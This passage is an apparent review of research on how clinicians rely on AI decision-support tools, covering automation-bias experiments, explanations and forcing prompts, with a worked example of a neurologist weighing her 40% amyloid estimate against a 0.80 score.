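In *Use of a digital tool to support the diagnostic process*, van Gils, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues (2024) gave 14 clinicians at five Dutch memory clinics a prototype based on cNeuro. It consisted of an online cognitive test, automatic measurements of the MRI scan, the Disease State Index and a report for the patient. The researchers note that clinicians and patients already viewed such tools positively, but that only highly specialised clinics were using them.

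The clinicians used at least one part of the tool for 34 of 43 patients. They looked at the index for 30 of these patients and used the patient report equally often. Although 38 patients completed the online cognitive test, clinicians consulted the results for only about half of the patients. MRI measurements were available for 27 patients, but only four clinicians looked at them, for ten patients in total.

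The index relies heavily on the MRI measurements, and a clinician who reads only the total cannot notice an error in them.

Use would probably have been even lower without the researchers, who trained the clinicians, uploaded the test results for them and had someone in each clinic to help. Even with this support, only 24 of the 43 patients had both a cognitive test and MRI measurements in the system, partly because one clinic's standard scan did not include the images the software needs. The clinicians named a high workload, lack of experience and missing data as the main obstacles.

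Most of the participants were geriatric specialists or doctors in training, and only two were neurologists. Jyrki Lötjönen, one of the two Combinostics employees who co-wrote the PredictND study, also co-wrote this one. The study did not test whether the tool made diagnoses more accurate.

### What is still under way

The PROMINENT study could fill part of this gap. An abstract in the collection *dementia care research and psychosocial factors* describes plans to test a decision-support tool at seven European memory clinics. The tool combines key patient data into a probability for the diagnosis and for the underlying disease process. The project will collect the views of clinicians, patients and carers, and will validate the tool. The abstract contains no results, so PROMINENT cannot yet support a decision to use such a tool.

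The table compares the studies that looked at clinicians' judgements or actions. None reports whether patients had better health or quality of life because a clinician had seen a score.

| Study | Real or simulated use | Accuracy | Confidence or trust | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruun and colleagues: PredictND, progression | Real patients, no control group | 76% without the tool, 77% with it | Up 4 points | Diagnosis after 1.7 years, no effect on health reported |
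| *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics*: PredictND, causes | Real patients, no control group | No significant change | Up 3 points | Later diagnosis, no effect on health reported |
| Xue and colleagues: Boston model | Past cases, ratings and scores averaged by calculation | AUROC up 26% in relative terms | Not tested, since no neurologist revised a rating | None |
| Monane and colleagues: QUIP I | Real patients, no control group | Not reported | Estimates moved towards the score | None reported |
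| Monane and colleagues: QUIP II | Real patients, no control group, intended actions only | Not measured | Estimates almost matched the score | Not measured |
| Practical Neurology: blood test trial | Virtual patients, randomised | Up 26 percentage points in early Alzheimer's disease | Not reported | None, as the patients were virtual |
| Boustani and colleagues: primary care | Real patients, randomised by clinic | Not checked; more diagnoses only with the questionnaire | Not measured | Earlier diagnosis with the questionnaire, no effect on health reported |
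| Gorenshtein and colleagues: nerve and muscle tests | Real patients, randomised | Report quality 0.94 with and without AI | Trust 3.7 out of 5 | None reported |

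## Over-reliance on wrong outputs, and whether explanations reduce it

A tool can raise clinicians' average accuracy and still lead them into mistakes they would not have made alone. To detect this, researchers need to know the correct answer and each clinician's judgement before and after seeing the output.

### How to measure reliance

Suppose a neurologist and a tool each decide whether 100 patients have Alzheimer's disease.

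| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist right on her own | 62 | 13 |
| Neurologist wrong on her own | 18 | 7 |

On her own, the neurologist is right in 62 + 13 = 75 cases. The tool is right in 62 + 18 = 80. They disagree about 31 patients. Once she sees the tool's answers, she adopts them in 8 of the 13 cases where only she was right, and in 12 of the 18 where only the tool was right. Her accuracy becomes

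75 − 8 + 12 = 79.

Her over-reliance is 8 / 13 = 62%, the share of the tool's errors that she adopted even though her own answer was right. Her under-reliance is 6 / 18 = 33%, the share of correct outputs that she rejected even though her own answer was wrong.

The neurologist got four more cases right with the tool, but the tool alone would have done slightly better. She deferred to it in 62% of disagreements when it was wrong and 67% when it was right, so she could barely tell good advice from bad. Her accuracy would have been about 78 if she had deferred in 20 of the 31 disagreements at random, and 93 if she had deferred only when the tool was right.

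Some researchers divide by all cases, which would make her over-reliance 8% and her under-reliance 6%, so readers need to know the denominator before comparing studies. Estimates based on few disagreements are also imprecise. With only 13 chances to over-rely, the 95% interval around 62% runs from roughly 35% to 88%. A good tool makes few mistakes, so researchers often plant wrong outputs to collect enough of them.

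A probability score needs a finer measure, because a clinician can move part of the way towards it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − tool's estimate).

If our patient's neurologist first puts the probability of amyloid at 40%, sees a score of 80% and settles on 70%, the weight is (40 − 70) / (40 − 80) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it.

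Nicolson and colleagues also check whether the tool's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, because the weight does not show whether she was right to move. Moving towards the tool's estimate counts as appropriate reliance if that estimate was closer, and as over-reliance if it wasn't.

This rule is too strict for a single patient with a probability score. Of 100 patients with a calibrated score of 0.80, about 20 will not have the condition, and a neurologist who accepted 0.80 for all of them made no error. It is more useful to call a score wrong when it is too high or too low for patients like the one being assessed. For example, the score may be too high if kidney disease has raised the patient's p-tau217.

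### Radiologists and false aneurysm alarms

The closest experiment in neurology concerns aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed around the brain. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists in Munich to each read the same 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart.

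In ten of the scans, the program had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists did not know this. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the program was right, and they had to look at its marks before the plain images. Both probably encouraged them to trust it.

| Without AI → with AI | Three residents | Three radiologists | Three neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
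| Certain that there was no aneurysm at the false mark (of 30 ratings) | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended for the false mark | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Share of real aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

The residents, who had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology, became much more suspicious of harmless vessels and recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans for them. Their specificity also fell, but this could be due to chance. Some may have changed their rating only from "certainly not" to "probably not" an aneurysm, which would leave the diagnosis unchanged but could still prompt another scan.

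The residents also gained the most from the program. With it they found all the real aneurysms, a total of 36 correct findings, compared with about 25 without it. Telling them to ignore the program's marks would have prevented the false alarms but also lost about 11 correct findings.

The neuroradiologists' apparent resistance was observed in only three people. Kim and colleagues also tested only false alarms, not missed aneurysms. Many of the readers assumed that the software had been optimised to miss very little and worried little about misses, so an unmarked aneurysm might have misled them more than a false mark.

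Aneurysms are rare, so most alarms in ordinary practice are false. Kim and colleagues consider a program with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, used where 2% of people have an aneurysm. In 10,000 people it would raise 182 true alarms and 1,617 false ones, so about one in ten alarms would be true. The paper gives 11.3%, but that figure is the true alarms divided by the false alarms rather than by all alarms.

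Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A study that measures only final recommendations would count this as over-reliance, although the radiologist's judgement has not changed.

The results apply only partly to probability scores. A radiologist can look at the marked vessel and decide whether it is an aneurysm, but a neurologist can't tell from a score of 0.80 that the blood sample stood too long. A wrong score may therefore be harder to reject. But a score of 0.80 also indicates some uncertainty, and the neurologist has the patient's history and examination as well.

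### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The clearest earlier estimate comes from breast imaging. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

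When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. The very experienced radiologists were less affected, but even they graded more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

The radiologists would have misgraded some of these mammograms without any suggestion, so an accuracy of 20% does not mean that over-reliance was 80%. The scale also has several neighbouring grades, which makes it easy to move one grade towards the suggestion. A neurologist who raises an estimate from 60% to 70% after seeing a high score may be making a similar small shift, and whether it changes the patient's care depends on the treatment threshold.

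Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, so the experiment shows what happens when an AI fails often and is weak evidence about the balance of benefit and harm in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In an interim analysis, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Readers can be vulnerable to wrong suggestions and still do better with an AI that seldom makes them.

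### Doctors who believed a label despite the evidence

In both imaging experiments, the doctors had to notice an error in a single image. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an error that recurred over dozens of patients.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the classification was unrelated to how well the drug worked.

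The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other. Although their rating for the second group was nearly correct, they had withheld the drug from nearly half of these patients.

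A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect: 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the correct rating was zero. They gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others.

Because the physicians believed the label, they also missed evidence against it. In the first experiment, they left an average of only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the second, physicians who treated more patients in a group tended to think the drug worked better in that group. They saw many treated patients recover and seem to have given too little weight to the fact that untreated patients recovered just as often.

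Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors normally follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons explain the early decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. All of them saw labels attributed to an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have trusted a colleague's labels less.

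Physicians in a memory clinic have even less opportunity to learn from outcomes than those in the experiments, who saw each result within seconds. A forecast of dementia may take five years to check. Neurologists who trust a score may also stop ordering the tests that would expose its errors, as the drop in planned amyloid tests in the QUIP II study suggests. But real patients have symptoms, scans and relatives' accounts that can contradict a label, none of which the experiments included.

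### The missing dementia experiment

Neither these experiments nor the PredictND trials nor the studies of blood scores showed neurologists a deliberately wrong multimodal dementia score. Another experiment may have done so, but the over-reliance figures from radiology can't substitute for its results.

The available dementia studies suggest that clinicians could rely on these outputs too much or too little. The specialists in QUIP II followed the blood score so closely that they would probably have followed many wrong scores too, whereas PredictND's users followed its clearest results too rarely. The type of output may explain the difference. Clinicians cannot determine amyloid status at the bedside, so they may defer to a blood test, but they can weigh a forecast of decline against their own judgement.

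### Explanations shown with wrong outputs

If clinicians follow wrong outputs because they cannot see how the tool reached them, explanations should reduce over-reliance. A fair test must compare clinicians who see wrong outputs with explanations to clinicians who see the same outputs without them.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that treated an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia. The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray.

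| What clinicians saw | Change from 73% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

In the trial, the heat-map explanation recovered about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is consistent with the explanation making matters slightly worse, having no effect or preventing more than half of the harm, but not with it preventing nearly all of it.

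A heat map was also a poor way to expose this kind of error. Colours on an X-ray cannot show that the model relies on age, but a list of each input's contribution, with age at the top, might. The result is therefore stronger evidence against heat maps than against lists of named test results, which are the more common way to explain multimodal dementia scores.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a smaller survey, compared eight types of explanation for AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. It had 33 participants, described in the abstract as physicians, although 15% were medical students. For each type of explanation, participants saw one correct and one false diagnosis. Across all types, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

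Participants rated a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report as the clearest and most practical explanation. Even with this combination, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses and were rated the least clear of the visual explanations. But preferring a format does not show that it protects against errors. Each format was tested with only one false AI diagnosis, so a difference between formats may reflect how difficult that X-ray was.

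An example in the paper shows how an explanation could expose an error. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but its written report does not mention this and instead describes a small pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. A careful reader can notice the mismatch by comparing the diagnosis with the report, without needing to interpret the image.

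### More trust without better judgement

Sleep medicine provides a more realistic test, because professionals did their usual work and the errors came from the AI itself. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep scorers marked arousals, which are short interruptions of sleep visible in the EEG. For some recordings, the AI only suggested where an arousal began. For others, it also showed its confidence, its decision cut-off and the signals that had most influenced the suggestion.

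The abstract reports that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI to check their own finished work. Performance here means the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked events that are real) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The scorers reached an F1 of 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without them, an increase of about 13%. The 30% figure comes only from dividing each result by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. The AI scored 0.66 on the recording with explanations and 0.75 on the one without, which gives ratios of 0.90 and 0.69. Because each condition used a different recording, differences between the recordings may account for as much of the gap as the explanations do. When scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start, they did slightly worse with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58).

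These figures also depend on a reference standard drawn from the same clinical dataset on which Kraft and colleagues had trained the model, so any scorer who moved towards the AI's output was likely to look more accurate.

The researchers therefore built a second standard, mainly from the scorers' unaided work. Against this consensus, the average F1 was 0.57 both with and without the AI. After checking their work with the AI, the eight scorers together marked 101 more correct events but also 273 more false ones. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. Explanations seem to have made them accept more suggestions. The consensus is uncertain, because the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, and some of the "false" events may have been real arousals that most people missed.

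The scorers' opinions were much more favourable than their results. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. All eight said the explanations helped them check the suggestions. One thought the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but by the consensus standard only about a third of its marks were correct. This scorer finished with 75 correct events and 236 false ones.

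The explanations could have prompted caution, yet trust remained high. A chart of the model's most influential signals put breathing movements and pulse at the top, but professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. One scorer noticed that the AI relied on very different data from those a human evaluator would normally use. A neurologist could make the same mistake with a list headed by an administrative code if she is reassured by seeing a list and doesn't ask whether its contents make sense.

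Checking explanations also took time. When scorers used the AI to review their work, the median session lasted 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When they had the AI's help from the start, it lasted 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. The researchers had asked scorers to engage with the explanations, and some scorers worked faster as they got used to them, so the difference would probably be smaller in routine use.

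### Helpful to some clinicians and harmful to others

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model identified as similar, with heat maps marking the matching areas.

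The model's estimate reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change could easily be due to chance. Six participants improved with the explanation, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days.

Adding the explanation hardly changed how much participants relied on the model. The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation. Participants relied on the model appropriately for 66% of images without the explanation and 69% with it. Both differences could be due to chance. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. PredictND's users also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

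Under-reliance was the larger problem, about twice as common as over-reliance when participants saw the explanation. One would expect this when the model is much better than the people using it, and here the model's average error was only 9.4 days. The participants normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, so they had little experience of estimating its age by eye. A neurologist judging a familiar pattern of memory loss would have more reason to trust her own view.

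Some participants found the explanations confusing because the similar images came from fetuses of a different age or showed another part of the skull. One lost interest in the model's advice after seeing them. Another wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation needed to use it confidently. Participants' agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 during the study.

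Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve their estimates (a correlation of 0.74), but with only ten participants, this relationship is uncertain. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit. All the participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Nicolson and colleagues planted no errors, so the study provides little evidence about whether explanations help people reject a seriously wrong estimate.

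The most encouraging result in neurology comes from the EEG model that compares a patient's recording with stored examples. Barnett and colleagues asked eight medical professionals to classify 100 recordings with and without the model, and their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. The model showed its suggestion together with the examples that explained it, and no group saw the suggestion alone, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the examples. The sonographer study makes it plausible that most of the gain came from the suggestion.

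### How consistent the findings are

The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of 57 studies. Over-reliance could still be common, because a study can detect it only if clinicians see wrong outputs. The review also describes under-reliance. In some studies, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. This is a particular risk with probability scores. A neurologist who remembers one patient with a score of 0.80 and no disease may distrust the tool, although about one in five patients with that score would not have the disease even if the tool were well calibrated.

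Two studies in the review found no change in reliance when researchers added explanations or integrated the tool into the clinical workflow. Kraft and colleagues cite a radiology study in which doctors did better with explanations that pointed to features in the patient's own image than with explanations based on comparison cases. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. The effect evidently depends on the type of explanation and on whether the output is right.

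According to Sánchez, randomised trials support the benefit of AI in limited detection tasks such as mammography, but the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weaker designs, which do not show how large the harm is or how long it lasts. This is a fair assessment of the experiments with planted errors, which use artificial cases and small groups. Still, their results agree across several specialties, so the problem is probably real.

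Experience only sometimes protects people from accepting wrong outputs. It helped in the aneurysm and mammography experiments, where senior readers had examined the same kind of image for years. It made no clear difference in the sonographer study, where the task was new to everyone. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians judging an unfamiliar treatment made much the same errors as members of the public had in an earlier study. Practice at the specific task therefore seems to matter more than seniority. A neurologist with 20 years in a memory clinic may easily recognise an implausible diagnosis but struggle to tell when a multimodal score is misleading.

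Training in AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had such training. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. These physicians failed to benefit from good advice, and training that only teaches doctors to be suspicious would not solve that problem.

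Relying on AI could also weaken the judgement clinicians need to catch errors. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain the fall. Whether relying on dementia scores weakens clinicians' judgement remains untested.

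### Should validation replace explanation?

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, perhaps clinicians should ask for better proof of accuracy instead. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that thorough validation serves the purposes of explanation more directly. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

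The argument depends partly on the claim that current explanations do not reliably show how a model reached an individual result. This is largely true of heat maps, because different methods often contradict one another on the same scan. The claim does not apply to the Disease State Index, which shows its actual arithmetic, or to Barnett's EEG model, which uses its stored examples in the calculation.

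Another assumption in the argument is that clinicians cannot use explanations to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The sleep scorers could not, and Jabbour's trial found no clear evidence that clinicians could. But these studies used heat maps and charts of 10 to 20 signals, not a short list of named results. With such a list, a neurologist might see that the largest contribution came from a memory test she already distrusts. The assumption is therefore plausible but unproven for dementia scores.

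Explanations could do harm if they created unjustified trust. The sleep study supports this concern, since trust rose while scorers accepted many false suggestions. But the sonographers' trust did not rise, and in Jabbour's trial explanations did not measurably increase the harm from biased predictions.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that validation can do the same job as explanations. Validation shows how accurate a tool was in a group of patients with acceptable inputs. Neurologists can use it to decide whether the tool suits patients like theirs, but it can't reveal that a particular patient took the memory test without her hearing aids. Validation is also limited for some groups of patients.

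Defenders of explanation reply that a clinician needs reasons to contest an output. If our patient's neurologist receives only a score of 0.80, she can accept or reject it. If she also learns that the score would be 0.70 without the memory test, she can discard that test and use 0.70 instead. She can also tell the patient or a colleague exactly what she disagrees with.

This reply justifies less than it appears to. To contest the score, the neurologist needs to see the inputs and recalculate it without any she doubts. A persuasive picture or fluent paragraph helps little with this and may discourage her from checking. The reply also depends on clinicians using reasons to challenge the output, whereas the sleep scorers mostly used them to confirm it.

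Validation should therefore come first, because no explanation can justify using a tool that has not proved accurate in similar patients. Once a tool has been validated, an explanation is worth having if it helps clinicians find faulty inputs, which validation cannot do. To test this, developers could give neurologists a mixture of correct scores and scores distorted by a specific fault, such as a blood value in the wrong units, and show the list of contributions to a randomly chosen half of the neurologists. If the list helped, those who saw it would follow fewer of the distorted scores than the others did, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

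## Deciding when score and clinician disagree, and telling the patient

Suppose the neurologist estimates a 40% probability that our patient has amyloid, and a validated multimodal tool gives a score of 0.80. The neurologist can recognise this disagreement only if she formed her own view before seeing the score. A sensible order for the consultation is therefore to record her own estimate, open the score, check the tool's fit and inputs, read the explanation, decide, and record the reason.

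### Judging before seeing the score

*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in 40 animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output together with each image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle marked findings scored 60% or above.

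The triangles had more influence on the radiologists who saw them from the start. This group reported 48% of the findings that the AI rated just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same for both. The group that judged before seeing the triangles reported 40% and 25%. The word "positive" beside a probability score could have a similar effect on a neurologist.

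Judging first may have given some protection against the AI's errors. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the group that did so was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% in the other group. When the AI was right, the group that judged first did slightly worse (94% against 96%). These differences are small, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%. The AI alone reached 94%.

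The radiologists who judged first could have gained from following the AI more often, but they changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where experts who judged first used advice less even when the AI was more accurate. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors after consulting an AI.

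Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after forming their own. On written cases, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group scored 9 percentage points higher than the second.

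The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so seeing its opinion early carried little risk. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the model's analysis shifted towards the physician's answer, even though they had told it to work independently. A probability score could have the same weakness if the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis is one of the inputs.

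Judging first gives a neurologist an estimate that the score has not influenced. That is a better reason for doing it than accuracy, since none of these studies shows that it makes neurologists more accurate. It also adds little time. Physicians who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer excluding those who did not follow the instructions. Clinicians may still resist, since most of the sleep scorers whom Kraft and colleagues studied preferred to have the AI's suggestions from the start. Yet their arousal counts were more accurate when they used the AI afterwards as a check.

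### Prompts that force a pause

Software can also make clinicians think before they accept an output, for example by delaying it or asking why it might be wrong. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

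Forcing prompts also made people less willing to follow correct outputs, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective prompts often annoyed their users. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three different prompts failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

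A warning that appears only when something looks wrong may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was in that case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

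Three other language models rated the advice to set the colour of the traffic light, so these physicians received extra information as well as a reason to pause. Advice that is wrong half the time also makes warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. Even so, the approach would suit dementia scores. Software could show a message such as "eGFR 40: p-tau217 may be falsely high" only when the patient has kidney disease.

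A simpler prompt is a question the neurologist asks herself. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) explored three such habits with ophthalmologists: judging first, justifying the decision and considering the opposite. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, recommends naming at least one plausible alternative before opening the output and asking what evidence would distinguish the two. Our patient's neurologist might write "amyloid 40%, otherwise probably vascular disease; MRI and amyloid PET would help". The note takes a few seconds to write, and she will need it again if the score surprises her.

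### Checking the score and asking a colleague

The neurologist should check the inputs before she reads the explanation. A persuasive list of what each input contributed to the score can make a faulty blood result look like good evidence, and checking her patient's kidney function first takes only a moment. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer was easier than solving the problem oneself. That condition holds for a named test result but not for a heat map.

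How long these steps take depends largely on the software. Clinicians in the Dutch usability study by van Gils and colleagues complained about having to log in to a separate website and enter data twice. Explanations added 18 to 28 minutes to the sleep scorers' sessions, but each session covered about three hours of recordings. A neurologist should need far less time to read a list of five named results.

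A second neurologist could help if the disagreement persists, but this requires another full review of the case. The best evidence on second readers comes from screening programmes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readings made after an AI's first reading with those made after a human's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (81% against 85%) because it raised more false alarms.

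More disagreement also means more work. The same paper cites two earlier studies in which the number of cases needing a further decision rose by 38% and 11% when an AI replaced one of the two readers. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that, in eye screening, further review can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not share it. A second neurologist who also overlooks the kidney disease would merely make the first more confident. The second neurologist should see the patient's results before learning the score or the first neurologist's opinion.

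### Four rules for a disagreement

Some disagreements are only apparent because the score and the neurologist's estimate are probabilities of different things. A neurologist who thinks there is a 40% chance that Alzheimer's disease is causing the symptoms can still agree that amyloid is 80% likely to be present. The two estimates are consistent if she thinks that amyloid, when present, has a 50% chance of being the cause, since 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

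Other disagreements are real but don't change the decision. With the earlier threshold of 0.10 for a follow-up visit, both 40% and 80% justify the appointment, so nobody needs to settle which is right. But with a threshold of 0.75 for a drug that removes amyloid, 40% is too low for treatment and 80% is high enough, so the neurologist needs a way to resolve the conflict.

The clinician could follow the score. This is the best rule when a tool has proved more accurate than clinicians in similar patients and its inputs are sound, as with the extreme PredictND results. It fails when an input is faulty or the patient has a condition the model does not cover. Following the score would also have misled the less experienced radiologists whom Kim and colleagues tested with false aneurysm alarms.

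The clinician is right to keep her own judgement when she has decisive information that the tool lacks, and she should be able to say what it is. A general feeling that the score is too high is a weaker reason. The veterinary radiologists kept nearly all their first opinions and were less accurate than the AI they disregarded.

Averaging the two figures works when their errors are similar in size but have different causes, because some of the errors cancel out. That is why it improved the ranking of patients in the Boston study. It fails when one side lacks a decisive fact. If the neurologist knows that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the average still gives half its weight to an invalid score. Averaging is also too cautious when each side has separate evidence for the same conclusion, since two independent reasons to suspect amyloid should make it more likely than either does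 alone.

The fourth rule is to obtain independent evidence, such as an amyloid PET scan or a spinal-fluid test. This is usually the best choice when the treatment threshold lies between the score and the clinician's estimate, but it costs money and takes time, and a lumbar puncture is unpleasant. The rule fails when the new evidence is not independent. For example, a second p-tau217 test could be falsely high for the same reason as the first. A new test is also wasted if the patient has already decided against treatment or if it measures something other than what is in dispute.

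### A clinician's 40% against a score of 80%

Our 72-year-old patient now has a diagnosis of MCI, an eGFR of 40, and no MRI. Her neurologist estimated the probability of amyloid at 40% from the history and memory tests, without seeing the blood result. The tool uses her age, memory tests, a plain p-tau217 measurement from the ALZpath assay and, if available, an MRI. Its score of 0.80 is the probability that a PET scan would show amyloid, so both figures estimate the same probability.

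The kidney result matters most. In the Korean study by Yun and colleagues, 15 of 18 people without amyloid tested positive on this assay if their eGFR was below 45. Even if the test detected everyone with amyloid, a positive result would be only 18 / 15 = 1.2 times as common in people who have it. The neurologist's odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 would rise to

0.67 × 1.2 = 0.80,

which is a probability of 44%. Eighteen people are a small group, and the true share of false positives could be as low as about 61%. The probability would then rise to 52%, still far below 80%.

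The same blood result would be much stronger evidence of amyloid if the patient's kidneys were healthy. Across the whole Korean group, about 13% of people without amyloid tested positive, so a positive result could be up to 1 / 0.13 = 7.7 times as common in people with amyloid. It could then raise the neurologist's first estimate of 40% to as much as 84%, and she should abandon that estimate rather than the score.

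The explanation supports this reading. Suppose the blood marker is at the top of the list of contributions, and the score falls to 0.45 when the neurologist runs the tool without it. That is close to her own estimate of 40%, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from a blood result that she has good reason to doubt.

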